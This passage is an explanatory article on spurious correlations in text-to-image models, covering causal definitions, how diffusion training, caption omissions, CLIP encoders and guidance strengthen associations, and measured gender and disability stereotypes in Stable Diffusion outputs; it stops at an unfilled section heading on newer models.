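# Spurious correlations in text-to-image training and whether explicit concept representations reduce them

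## What is a spurious correlation in a model that turns text into images?

A text-to-image model produces pictures from written descriptions, which it learns to do from a large collection of captioned images. Photographs of cows tend to include grass, so a model trained on them tends to put grass under its cows, even though cows don't cause the grass to be there. Statisticians call such a link a spurious correlation. Researchers have tried several ways of weakening these links in image generators. One is to build the model around explicit variables for concepts, such as "cow" and "pasture", in the hope that it will learn something closer to the causal structure of a scene. Evaluating this approach requires defining some terms that the field uses loosely.

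### How the model learns

Developers train text-to-image models on pairs of images and captions, usually gathered from the web. A text encoder, a neural network that is often trained beforehand, converts each caption into lists of numbers. The image generator is usually a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small denoising steps.

During training, the program takes an image x₀, draws a random noise pattern ε and mixes the two into xₜ = a·x₀ + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1. A larger b leaves less of the image. The network receives the mixture, the noise level t and the encoded caption c, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights until the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² is small on average over all images and noise levels. The estimate that minimizes this error is an average of ε over all the images that could have produced the mixture,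 with more weight on those that fit the mixture and the caption well.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. If the predictions were exact, the results would be samples from p(image | text), the distribution of images that go with a given text in the population the training pairs came from. Some generators instead build an image piece by piece, but they are also trained to approximate this distribution. No term in the objective refers to causes. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that a model can sample from a distribution as a black box, without a conceptual understanding of the mechanisms behind it.

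### A thousand photographs

The standard illustration comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, who imagine a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most of its cow pictures show green pasture and most of its camel pictures show desert, and the network ends up sorting landscapes. Numbers make the example more useful. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs:

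| | Pasture | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Camel | 50 | 450 | 500 |

In the broad sense, a correlation is any observed relationship between two variables. Here it is strong, because P(pasture | cow) is 450/500, or 0.9, and P(pasture | camel) is only 0.1.

Now suppose that location produced the correlation. Half the photographs come from farm country, where the ground is all grass and nine in ten animals are cows. The other half come from the desert, where the ground is all sand and nine in ten animals are camels. Location is then a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two features occur together although neither causes the other.

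An *intervention* sets one variable from outside while the mechanisms behind the others stay as they are. Zhang, in the lecture *Introduction*, quotes the definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose notation for it is do(·): one lifts the variable from its old mechanism and puts it under a new one that simply fixes its value. For the photographs, do(cow) would mean leading a cow to every spot where a photographer stood, whatever animal was there before. The ground would not change. Zhang's slides give the two formulas side by side, and with the numbers filled in they read:

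P(pasture | cow) = Σ P(pasture | cow, location) · P(location | cow) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

P(pasture | do(cow)) = Σ P(pasture | cow, location) · P(location) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

P(pasture | cow) and P(pasture | do(cow)) differ only in how they weight the possible locations. Finding a cow in a photograph is evidence about where the photographer was, but bringing a cow to a location gives no such evidence. P(pasture | do(cow)) and P(pasture | do(camel)) are both 0.5, so the choice of animal has no effect on the ground when someone sets it by hand. The correlation between animal and ground is spurious because it is a statistical link between two features in the training data that would vanish if one were set independently of whatever produced the link.

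The same thousand photographs could also result from *selection bias*, without any common cause. The correlation would then arise from which images people took, kept or captioned. If a website had 1,800 pictures, 450 of each combination, and its editors kept every cow on grass and every camel on sand but only one in nine of the other pictures, the resulting table would be identical. Arjovsky and colleagues also attribute the correlation in their cow example to selection bias. Another possibility is that farmers sow grass wherever they keep cows, in which case P(pasture | do(cow)) would be 0.9 and the correlation would not be spurious.

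All three histories fit the counts equally well. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt to build causal structure into an image generator, notes that one cannot in general recover the causal graph without experiments or further assumptions, even for two variables. The figure of 0.5 therefore depends on the story about location as much as on the table.

### Filling in, overriding and spilling over

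Complaints about spurious correlations in image generators run together three behaviours that deserve separate names.

When a user asks for "a photo of a cow", the model has to choose the ground under the animal, and choosing such unspecified details is *filling in*. A model that had learned the thousand photographs perfectly would sample from p(image | text) and choose pasture nine times in ten. That would match its data and satisfy most users. Sampling from the interventional distribution instead would put half the cows on sand. Kocaoglu and colleagues give a starker example from CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities. The probability that a face is male given that it has a mustache is about 1, but the probability that it is male given do(mustache) is 0.42, the share of men in the collection. A user who asked for "a face with a mustache" and got women more than half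 the time would have the causally correct answer, but probably not the one they wanted. Filling in is a problem when the model exaggerates the rate in its data (for example, by choosing pasture 99 times in 100) or when people have reason to object to the rate itself.

*Overriding* occurs when the prompt specifies the ground but the model follows the correlation instead, as when the prompt is "a cow standing on sand" and the picture shows grass. If captions name the ground, the 50 photographs of cows on sand show what the model should produce for such a prompt, so it has failed by the standard of its own training objective as well as by a causal one. If the training data had no such photographs, the model would have failed to generalize to an unseen combination, though the user would still get the wrong picture.

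The third behaviour, *spilling over*, appears in edits. A user asks for the cow in a picture to be replaced with a camel, and the model also changes the grass to sand. The user wanted to know how this particular picture would look with a different animal in it. Zhang uses an example about smoking to distinguish that kind of question from ordinary prediction. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and coughing, so yellow fingers help predict a cough, but painting someone's fingers yellow will not cause one. Whether George, who coughs and has clean fingers, would have coughed if his fingers had been yellow is a counterfactual question about a single case. An edit is also a counterfactual question, and if location determined the ground, the grass should stay.

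Filling in faithfully can force a model to spill over when a user edits a prompt. A common way to edit is to keep the starting noise and change one word. Over many random starts, a model that is faithful to the thousand photographs must show pasture in 90% of its cow pictures and in only 10% of its camel pictures. However it uses the noise, at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of the starts must then give grass under the cow and sand under the camel. Learning p(image | text) better cannot remove this effect. To keep the ground the same, the user can name it in both prompts, or the editing method can hold it fixed by some other means.

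### Fish, wheels and nurses

Cows and camels are an easy case because nobody thinks a cow needs a green background. The definition is harder to apply to other pairs, and these show that it matters which of the two features one sets.

Fish appear in photographs with water because they live in it. Putting a fish on a kitchen counter doesn't make water appear, so the fish does not cause the water. Draining a pond does remove its fish, so the link is causal in the direction from water to fish. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reads a similar case differently: a bird's physical characteristics confound its habitat and the label people give it, because they cause both. A fish's gills do the same for the water and the word "fish". All of these readings are defensible, and the choice between them makes surprisingly little difference for a generator.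 Adding water to "a fish" is sensible filling in, but adding it to "a fish on a kitchen counter" overrides the prompt, even though the correlation has good biological reasons.

Wheels are part of a car. Setting "car" also adds wheels because manufacturers build cars with them, so the link survives the intervention and is not spurious. Setting "wheels" does not add a car, because carts and bicycles have wheels too. If a prompt asks for a car on blocks with its wheels off, a model that cannot draw one has still failed to follow the prompt.

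The definition helps least with nurses. Most nurses are women because of schooling, hiring and custom. If a lottery assigned people to nursing, the share of women among nurses would fall to their share of the population. The correlation is therefore spurious in the direction a prompt works, from "nurse" to the sex of the person in the picture, as in the mustache example. But the correlation does exist today, so a model that usually depicts a nurse as a woman may be accurate. People who object usually do so because the pictures reinforce a stereotype, and that objection would apply even if the correlation were entirely causal.

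Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that working researchers mostly reason in this second way. Very few of the 65 papers in their first round used causal theory to define "spurious." Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalize to unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. The nurse correlation generalizes but does harm. Arjovsky and colleagues' verbal definition, a correlation that we do not expect to hold in the future as it held in the past, is about generalization. In their example, pasture lies behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, so it is not a stable property of cows. Bell and Wang also give an example of a correlation that is stable but not causal. High tides and bright nights go together because the moon causes both.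 Changing the tide would not light up the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is still reliable for prediction.

The causal definition is still the right one for testing the claim that models with concept variables learn causal structure, because that claim is about what happens under intervention. But it is a poor guide to which correlations a generator should lose.

### What a concept variable would have to do

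A *concept variable* is a separate component of a model meant to represent one meaningful feature, such as "smiling" or "beak". In a concept bottleneck, the best-known design of this kind, all information must pass through a layer of these variables before reaching the output. In the ideal that Moran and Aragam describe for images, changing the "style" component changes the picture's style and keeps its content.

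A concept variable is *causally meaningful* if setting it changes only that concept and its real effects. Replacing the cow with a camel should change the animal and its shadow but not the grass. The definition includes real effects because some concepts cause others. In the graph that Kocaoglu and colleagues assume for faces, gender causes mustaches. Setting gender to female should therefore remove the mustache, but setting the mustache should not change gender, because an intervention on a variable affects its effects and not its causes.

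*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) sets a stricter standard. It calls a representation disentangled when its components stand for features that do not causally affect one another at all, though the features may still be correlated through a common cause. Animal and ground meet this standard in the thousand photographs, but gender and mustache do not. Wang and Jordan's own example of a rabbit and the open sea also fails, because the presence of a rabbit rules out certain backgrounds.

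The same paper contains the most developed causal account of what it means for a representation to be *non-spurious*, and Wang (2025), in *Representation Learning*, has since restated its approach. The question is whether a feature Z of an image is a sufficient cause of the image's label Y. Formally, non-spuriousness is the probability of sufficiency,

P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y),

where Y(Z = z) is the label the image would have had with the feature forced to the value z. In plainer terms: take a picture that lacks both the feature and the label, add the feature, and see whether the label follows. Paint grass under a camel and an annotator will still write "camel". Give the animal the shape of a cow and the annotator will write "cow". Wang and Jordan have a companion measure, the probability of necessity, for features that are redundant instead of spurious, such as four legs once a dog's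 face is in view.

Neither probability can be calculated directly from a dataset, so they prove a lower bound on the chance that a feature is both necessary and sufficient: P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)). In the thousand photographs, the bound for the label "cow" is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for grass and 1 for the shape of a cow. With ordinary conditional probabilities instead of do(·), grass would score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

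Estimating that bound from ordinary data requires further assumptions, including that the spurious feature and the genuine one sometimes appear without each other. When the two coincide perfectly, Wang and Jordan's algorithm captures neither. Its results are mixed even when they coincide less than perfectly. On handwritten 3s and 8s coloured red or green, its accuracy stayed close to the best achievable as the link between digit and colour grew stronger, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell. On CelebA faces, the gains were small. For five pairs of attributes whose correlation was near 0.8 in training and near −0.8 in the test, its accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for a network trained directly on the labels. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images without any labels, did better on three of the seven pairs tested.

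The account also concerns classifiers. Wang and Jordan assume that an annotator looks at the finished image and then writes the label, so causation runs from pixels to word, the reverse of its direction in a generator. A generator can still be tested the same way, by changing one feature, holding the rest fixed and looking at what follows.

Two weaker properties are often mistaken for this one. A variable is interpretable if people can say what it tracks, and steerable if turning it up or down changes the picture in the expected direction. Suppose a model trained on the thousand photographs has a variable labeled "cow" that actually responds to green ground. It agrees with the true label on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, so it looks like a decent cow detector. Turning it up adds more grass to the picture, and also more cows, because the generator has learned that the two go together. The variable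 therefore seems interpretable, and it is steerable. A variable that represented "cow on grass" as a single unit would do at least as well on both.

A good fit to the training data would not expose the error either. Moran and Aragam note that generative models with entirely different internals can produce identical distributions, which is why the conditions under which data determine the true concepts (the problem of identifiability) are so important here. Kocaoglu and colleagues report a similar problem for models whose designers supply a causal graph. If the graph has the wrong arrows, the conditional distributions can still be correct while the interventional ones are wrong. In the example, the error shows up in the 100 photographs where animal and ground do not match, because the "cow" variable is wrong in every one.

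## Why does training on captioned images produce spurious associations?

A text-to-image model can learn to draw grass under cows even when training works as intended, because the objective rewards it for matching its training images, in which cows and grass often appear together. Other parts of the process can then make the association stronger than it was in the data, or tie it to words that should be unrelated.

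### A perfect fit copies the confounding

Suppose every caption in the thousand photographs reads either "a photo of a cow" or "a photo of a camel", and let q be the share of the model's cow pictures that show pasture. Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the model that gives the training pictures the highest probability. For the ground in the 500 cow photographs, the average log-likelihood is

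0.9 · log q + 0.1 · log(1 − q),

which peaks at q = 0.9. With natural logarithms, its value there is −0.325. A model that used the interventional figure of 0.5 would score −0.693. The causally correct answer therefore costs 0.368 per cow photograph, and training pushes the model away from it.

Diffusion models minimize a denoising loss, which is a reweighted version of a bound on the likelihood (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*). The result for the ground is the same as if they maximized the likelihood directly. When noise hides almost the whole picture, the estimate with the smallest error is close to an average over all the cow photographs, 90% of which show grass. As the noise clears, each picture settles on one ground or the other, and 90% would settle on grass if the network's estimates were exact.

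Ten thousand more photographs from the same farms and deserts would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. Longer training can help a model that exaggerates the rate in its data. Li and colleagues saved copies of a diffusion model at several points during its training on CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces, and used each copy to generate a blond person from the same starting noise. Blond men, who are rare in the collection, became more likely as training went on. One series of samples is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the mathematics, since better training moves the model towards the rate in the data and does not push it further.

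### What captions leave out

People who write captions don't describe everything in a picture, and their omissions aren't random. Suppose they call a cow on grass "a cow", but mention the sand in 40 of the 50 pictures of cows on sand. The plain caption "a cow" then covers 450 pictures with grass and 10 with sand, so P(pasture | "a cow") is 450/460, or 97.8%, compared with 90% across all 500 photographs. The photographs are the same as before, but a model that fits these captions perfectly will show pasture more often than they do when prompted with "a cow".

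Omitting words from captions can also change how a model interprets the remaining words. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect with a very small diffusion model. The researchers trained it on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then prompted it for a blue triangle, which was not in the training data. The prompts were short lists of numbers encoding shape and colour rather than sentences. The researchers masked the part of the prompt that meant "red" for a chosen share of the red triangles. They never masked the test prompts, and they used separate classifiers to judge the shape and colour of the output.

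With no masking, the model learned to draw a blue triangle. As the share of masked prompts rose, it took longer to learn, and the triangles it drew shifted from blue through purple to red. When every red-triangle prompt lacked its colour, the model drew a red triangle when asked for a blue one. The training pictures were the same in every run, so the missing words must have caused the difference.

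If a prompt specifies only "triangle" and the picture is always red, the model can reduce its training loss by producing red whenever it receives "triangle". When a later prompt asks for a blue triangle, the model mixes the learned red with the requested blue and produces purple. Park and colleagues reproduced this shift with a simple equation in which the target colour moves away from blue in proportion to the share of masked prompts. They suggest that the same problem affects strawberries, because captions seldom mention that a strawberry is red. When they asked one of the leading image generators of the time for a yellow strawberry, it drew a red one.

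Sometimes the models that failed could already draw the right picture, but the prompt did not bring it out. With half of the red-triangle prompts masked, models from three of five training runs still could not draw a blue triangle from an ordinary prompt after 2,000 training steps. But when the researchers made the prompt's "blue" bluer than any in the training set, models from all five runs drew the triangle correctly after about 1,000 steps.

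### Combinations that never occur

The blue triangle is an example of a more general problem. The *training support* is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data, and it is partial when some possible combinations are missing. *Compositional generalization* means producing the correct output for a missing combination whose concepts each appeared separately in the data.

The training loss is an average over training pairs, so it has no term for a missing combination. If the 50 photographs of cows on sand were deleted, two models could behave identically on all the remaining prompts and have the same loss, even if one drew a cow on sand when asked for "a cow on sand" and the other drew a cow on grass. Large datasets have the same problem, because the number of combinations grows much faster than any collection of photographs. Twenty concepts that can each be present or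 absent already make 2²⁰ combinations, over a million.

A network's output for a missing combination therefore depends on its design and on how training unfolds. Park and colleagues studied this with full prompts, training a model on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then testing it on small blue ones. They defined the *concept signal* of a feature as the amount by which the picture changes when that feature changes. Increasing the contrast between red and blue raised the signal for colour, and increasing the difference between large and small circles raised the signal for size. The model learned concepts with a stronger signal faster. Partway through training, when prompted for a "small blue circle", it produced a picture close to one of the classes it had seen, with the stronger-signal concept right and the other wrong. The experiment involved only circles, but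 by the same reasoning a generator might learn to draw grass before it learns to draw cows, because a large stretch of pasture changes more of a picture than the shape of a distant cow does.

With further training, some runs shifted quite suddenly towards the correct image. From about 6,000 steps, the researchers could get small blue circles from every run by adding a "blue" component to the network's internal activations or by exaggerating the colour in the prompt. With ordinary prompts, some runs produced them reliably only after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

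Park and colleagues trained a model on real photographs from CelebA, leaving out one combination of gender and smiling, and it eventually learned to produce that combination on request. A model trained without women wearing hats still drew bareheaded women after two million steps when asked for women in hats, but changing its internal activations produced women in hats from about 500,000 steps onwards.

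The bareheaded women are a case of overriding, since the prompt asked for a hat and the model followed the correlation instead. The experiment shows that overriding can happen because the prompt is weakly connected to the network's internals, even when the network is able to draw the combination. This is encouraging for methods that act on internal variables directly, but it doesn't prove that the network stores "woman" and "hat" as separate concepts, as Park and colleagues propose. They knew which picture they wanted and could choose the direction and strength of the change to the activations, so their success shows only that some setting of the activations produces a woman in a hat. A causally meaningful variable would also have to leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

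### Text encoders that only have to tell captions apart

The text encoder that reads the prompt has a training history of its own. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, took theirs from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI introduced in 2021 to match images with captions. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores their similarity. Its loss is *contrastive*: training compares each correct pair with incorrect ones. For image i in a batch of image-caption pairs, the loss is

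−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/γ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/γ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and γ sets how much small differences count. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. The loss falls whenever the correct caption gains on the others, whatever feature of the picture was responsible.

Suppose a batch holds one random cow photograph and one random camel photograph. A network that used only the ground would match both captions correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In 18% of cases both animals would be on the same ground, so the network would have to guess, and in the remaining 1% it would swap the captions. Using the animal would be more accurate, but using the ground alone already removes most of the error.

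In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that this can lead to serious mistakes in a simplified linear version of CLIP. In their model, each image has a genuine feature with mean strength 1 and variance σ², and a spurious feature of strength μ that varies less and almost always agrees with the label. If μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, the trained model misclassifies at least about half of the images in which the two features disagree. When σ² = 1, a spurious feature 1.5 times as strong as the genuine one is enough. A background that fills most of a photograph could plausibly meet that condition, though real CLIP networks are far from linear.

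Another incentive appears late in training. If three captions in a batch describe an image equally well, an ideal encoder scores them equally, so the one paired with the image gets a probability of one third. The lowest loss the encoder can reach from meaning alone is then log 3. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) shows that the encoder can go below this floor only by using incidental cues that single out the paired caption. In experiments on synthetic data, the floor could be calculated before training, and accuracy declined once the loss fell below it. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on the same facts did not decline in this way.

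### How much does CLIP rely on backgrounds?

Wang and colleagues also tested real CLIP models. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife sightings, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on them. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they kept the photographs with the background on which the model did best ("easy") and those with the background on which it did worst ("hard"). This test, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones.

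That model's drop of 30 points is probably inflated, because its own mistakes determined which backgrounds went into the test. Other CLIP models dropped by between 9 and 24 points. More data of the same kind made little difference. For one network design, increasing the training set from 400 million pairs to about two billion changed the drop from 20.9 points to 20.0. Among the models trained on the larger collection, larger networks did better, with drops falling from 20.0 points to 10.6. Careful filtering of the data also helped. Models trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, often had smaller drops than comparable CLIP models, but that comparison is unfair to CLIP because the test was built around CLIP's weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) used a different set of misleading images and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than simple classifiers trained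 on labels.

Later work has cast doubt on how much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal before classifying it, yet the gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at about 10 points for one large CLIP model and 6 for another. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked regions of each image in turn to see which ones a CLIP model's answer depended on. They traced only 6.2% of its errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones to the background. In most cases, the model relied on the animal but confused it with a similar species, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

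Changing the background directly does lower CLIP's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 different settings. Accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though some classes hardly changed and a few lost more than 50 points. The editing model may have damaged some of the objects, which would make the background look more important than it is. Even so, these studies most likely show that CLIP does rely on backgrounds, heavily for some objects, and that CounterAnimal overstates how often this explains CLIP's errors. The title of *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), an audit of 194 models, indicates that larger models still have the problem.

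Spurious associations also arise in ordinary training on labels, not only in contrastive training. Wang and colleagues gave CLIP further training on pictures in which each kind of object appeared against a particular background colour 80% of the time. The model was about as vulnerable to this correlation with the contrastive loss as with ordinary training on labels, even when the captions named the colour. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) studied a CLIP model that had received further training on ImageNet labels. The model recognized every peafowl in a set of generated pictures, but when the pictures also contained firefighters, it recognized only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck".

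These tests all examine CLIP's image encoder, but a generator uses its text encoder. If the text encoder only represented "cow" and "grass" with similar numbers, the generator could learn to compensate, since it trains on real pictures. But it cannot recover a distinction that the encoder discards. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a text encoder can reach the best possible value of an idealized contrastive loss and still give the same output when someone swaps, replaces or adds a word. Such an encoder might not distinguish "a bulb in the grass" from "grass in a bulb". The theorem shows that these encoders exist, but not that training usually finds them. If an encoder did give the same output for "a cow on sand" and "a cow", the generator would have to choose the ground as though the user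 had never mentioned sand.

### Guidance can sharpen the correlation

A model that has learned the 90% rate correctly may still exceed it when it generates pictures. Most diffusion systems use *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that makes the output follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining them:

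ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + w · [ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)].

The number w is the guidance scale. Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

In an idealized form, guidance samples pictures in proportion to p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ, where p(x) is the probability of a picture without any prompt and p(c | x) is the probability that the prompt describes it. To see the effect on the ground, let x be the ground alone. Pasture and sand are equally common in the thousand photographs, and the animal is a cow in 90% of the pasture pictures and 10% of the sand pictures. For the prompt "cow":

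- at w = 1, the share of pasture is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%
- at w = 2, it is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 = 98.8%

At w = 7.5, a common default in software for Stable Diffusion, sand would appear about once in 14 million pictures.

The calculation assumes that the ground is the only evidence for the cow. In a clear, finished picture the cow itself is visible, so p(c | x) is 1 whether it stands on grass or sand, and raising 1 to a power changes nothing. If guidance acted only on finished pictures, the share of pasture would stay at 90%. But samplers apply guidance from the start, when the picture may be little more than blurred patches of colour. At that point a green patch is evidence for a cow, and guidance strengthens it. Real samplers only approximate the idealized form, so the toy figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

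*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports this kind of exaggeration in samples from diffusion models trained on images with strong spurious correlations. The researchers used the samples to help train less biased classifiers. They generated the samples with classifier-free guidance, so it is hard to tell how much the guidance amplified the correlations and how much the training did.

Guidance should have the opposite effect when a prompt names the ground. For "a cow on sand", a patch of sand is better evidence for the prompt than a patch of grass, so a larger w should make the model less likely to override the prompt. This works only if the model can already draw the combination. Park and colleagues found that guidance did nothing for their missing classes until the point in training when changing the model's internal activations also began to work.

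### Do generative models resist shortcuts?

Li and colleagues argue for a seemingly opposite conclusion, that learning to generate images protects a model from relying on spurious features. They tested this by using generative models as classifiers. To classify a photograph, they add noise to it, use a diffusion model to predict the noise given each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. By Bayes' rule, this approximates picking the most probable label when the labels are equally common.

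They compared these classifiers with ordinary ones on five datasets in which a spurious feature becomes less reliable, or the source of the data changes, between training and testing. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the hardest test group contains birds on the wrong background. The table gives accuracy in percent on the hardest group, or on new data for Camelyon. The middle column shows the best of three methods designed to counter spurious features that haven't been identified in advance.

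| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Best specialized method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers came first on all five, although the margin on CelebA is tiny. On CivilComments, however, the generative classifier was less accurate on ordinary test data, at 79.8% compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier. CivilComments is a text dataset, and the generative classifier used for it was a language model instead of a diffusion model.

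Li and colleagues attribute the generative classifiers' advantage to their training objective. An ordinary classifier that has learned to use the background is soon confident and correct on most of its training examples. Its loss on those examples is then almost flat, so further training does little to make it use the bird itself. A generative model is trained to model the whole image, so it must learn the beak and feet even if the water predicts the label well. Consistent with this explanation, measurements on CivilComments showed that the training signal from typical examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one. Neither enlarging the ordinary classifiers nor training one to model the text as an additional task closed the gap.

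The argument is sound for classification, but a model that classifies well can still generate correlated pictures. Given a photograph of a cow on sand, a generative classifier compares how probable the image is under each label. Sand appears in 10% of cow pictures and 90% of camel pictures, so the sand favours "camel" by 9 to 1. If the animal's shape is a thousand times more probable for a cow than for a camel, the combined evidence favours "cow" by about 111 to 1. Asked to draw a cow, the same model will still put pasture under it nine times in ten, because generation depends on the probabilities themselves rather than on the ratio between them.

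The advantage disappears when the evidence from the genuine feature is too weak. In the same calculation, if the shape favoured "cow" by only 5 to 1, the ground would outweigh it and the classifier would predict "camel". Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations. When the genuine feature was very consistent within each class, a simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious one after as few as 16 training examples. When they made the genuine feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one.

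Li and colleagues note that a model's ability to classify images is only loosely connected to its ability to generate them. An early version of their CelebA model was already about 90% accurate at recognizing blond hair while its pictures still had obvious defects. They also show that mixing a generative classifier with any other image distribution, in the same proportion for every label, doesn't change its accuracy. The mixture could generate almost nothing but cows on grass and still recognize a cow on sand. A good score on Waterbirds is therefore evidence that a model has learned what the birds look like, but little evidence of where it will put them.

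## How strong are these associations in real image generators, and are they fading?

Researchers usually measure these associations by generating hundreds of pictures from a short prompt and using software to count what appears in them. The counts are often lopsided, but it is hard to tell whether the cause is the training data, the generator, the wording of the prompt or the counting software.

### Engineers in the data and in the output

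*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of the training data from that of the generator, though it is now several years old. It studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They used CLIP to label the people as male or female and discarded any image where its confidence was below 90%. They did the same with a sample of 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the study tests how the model fills it in when the prompt leaves it out.

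Their measure of amplification compares how far the two sets of images are from an even split:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Amplification for version 1.4 averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts.

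Much of that gap came from the captions, because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the data, but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the pictures are women. If we drop the captions that state gender, about 6 women and 56 men remain, and the share of women falls from 20% to 10%. Given a prompt that also leaves out gender, such as "mechanic", a model that had learned its data perfectly would then draw women about 10% of the time. For engineers, 10% of the pictures whose captions had no gender words showed women, the same rate as in the model's output.

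When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions without gender words, the average amplification fell to 8.66 points. Choosing captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68. That last figure is misleadingly low because more than half of the captions state the person's gender, and the model almost always depicted the stated gender. For captions that didn't state a gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

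Stable Diffusion therefore mostly reproduced the correlation in its data, and guidance apparently sharpened it much less than the toy calculation for pasture and sand would suggest. This explains the source of the imbalance but doesn't help someone who types "engineer" and gets men in nine images out of ten. The finding also may not hold for current generators, and checking would require their training data, which most developers now keep private.

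The results also depended heavily on the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so two testers using different prompts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. After both caption corrections, the amplification was 1.11 points for the face prompt and 8.72 for the portrait prompt.

### Jogging women and running men

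Even near-synonyms can change who appears in a picture. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) prompted SDXL-Lightning, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion, for photos of young, middle-aged and old people jogging, running or sprinting. They used the object detector Florence 2 to list the objects in each image. Women appeared in roughly 60% of the jogging pictures, and men in about 80% of the running pictures. Florence 2 detected a woman together with leggings 205 times for jogging, 23 for running and 4 for sprinting.

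The experiment tests filling in, since the prompts say only "person", but it also implies a minimum amount of spilling over. If each picture shows one person, women appear in at most about 20% of the running pictures. By the same reasoning as for the cows and camels, changing only the verb from "running" to "jogging", with the same starting noise, must change the person into a woman in at least 60 − 20 = 40% of cases.

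Abdel Magid and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 images for each of a series of prompts about disability. For "a person with a disability", nearly every picture contained a wheelchair, although most disabled people don't use one. People with "a limb difference" usually wore shorts, and some held branch-like sticks that may have been meant as crutches. Selection bias is a plausible cause, because a photographer illustrating disability needs something visible, and a wheelchair is an obvious choice. The researchers did not compare these pictures with training images, so their results don't show whether the model exaggerated the rate in its data or copied it.

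### Are newer models less stereotyped?

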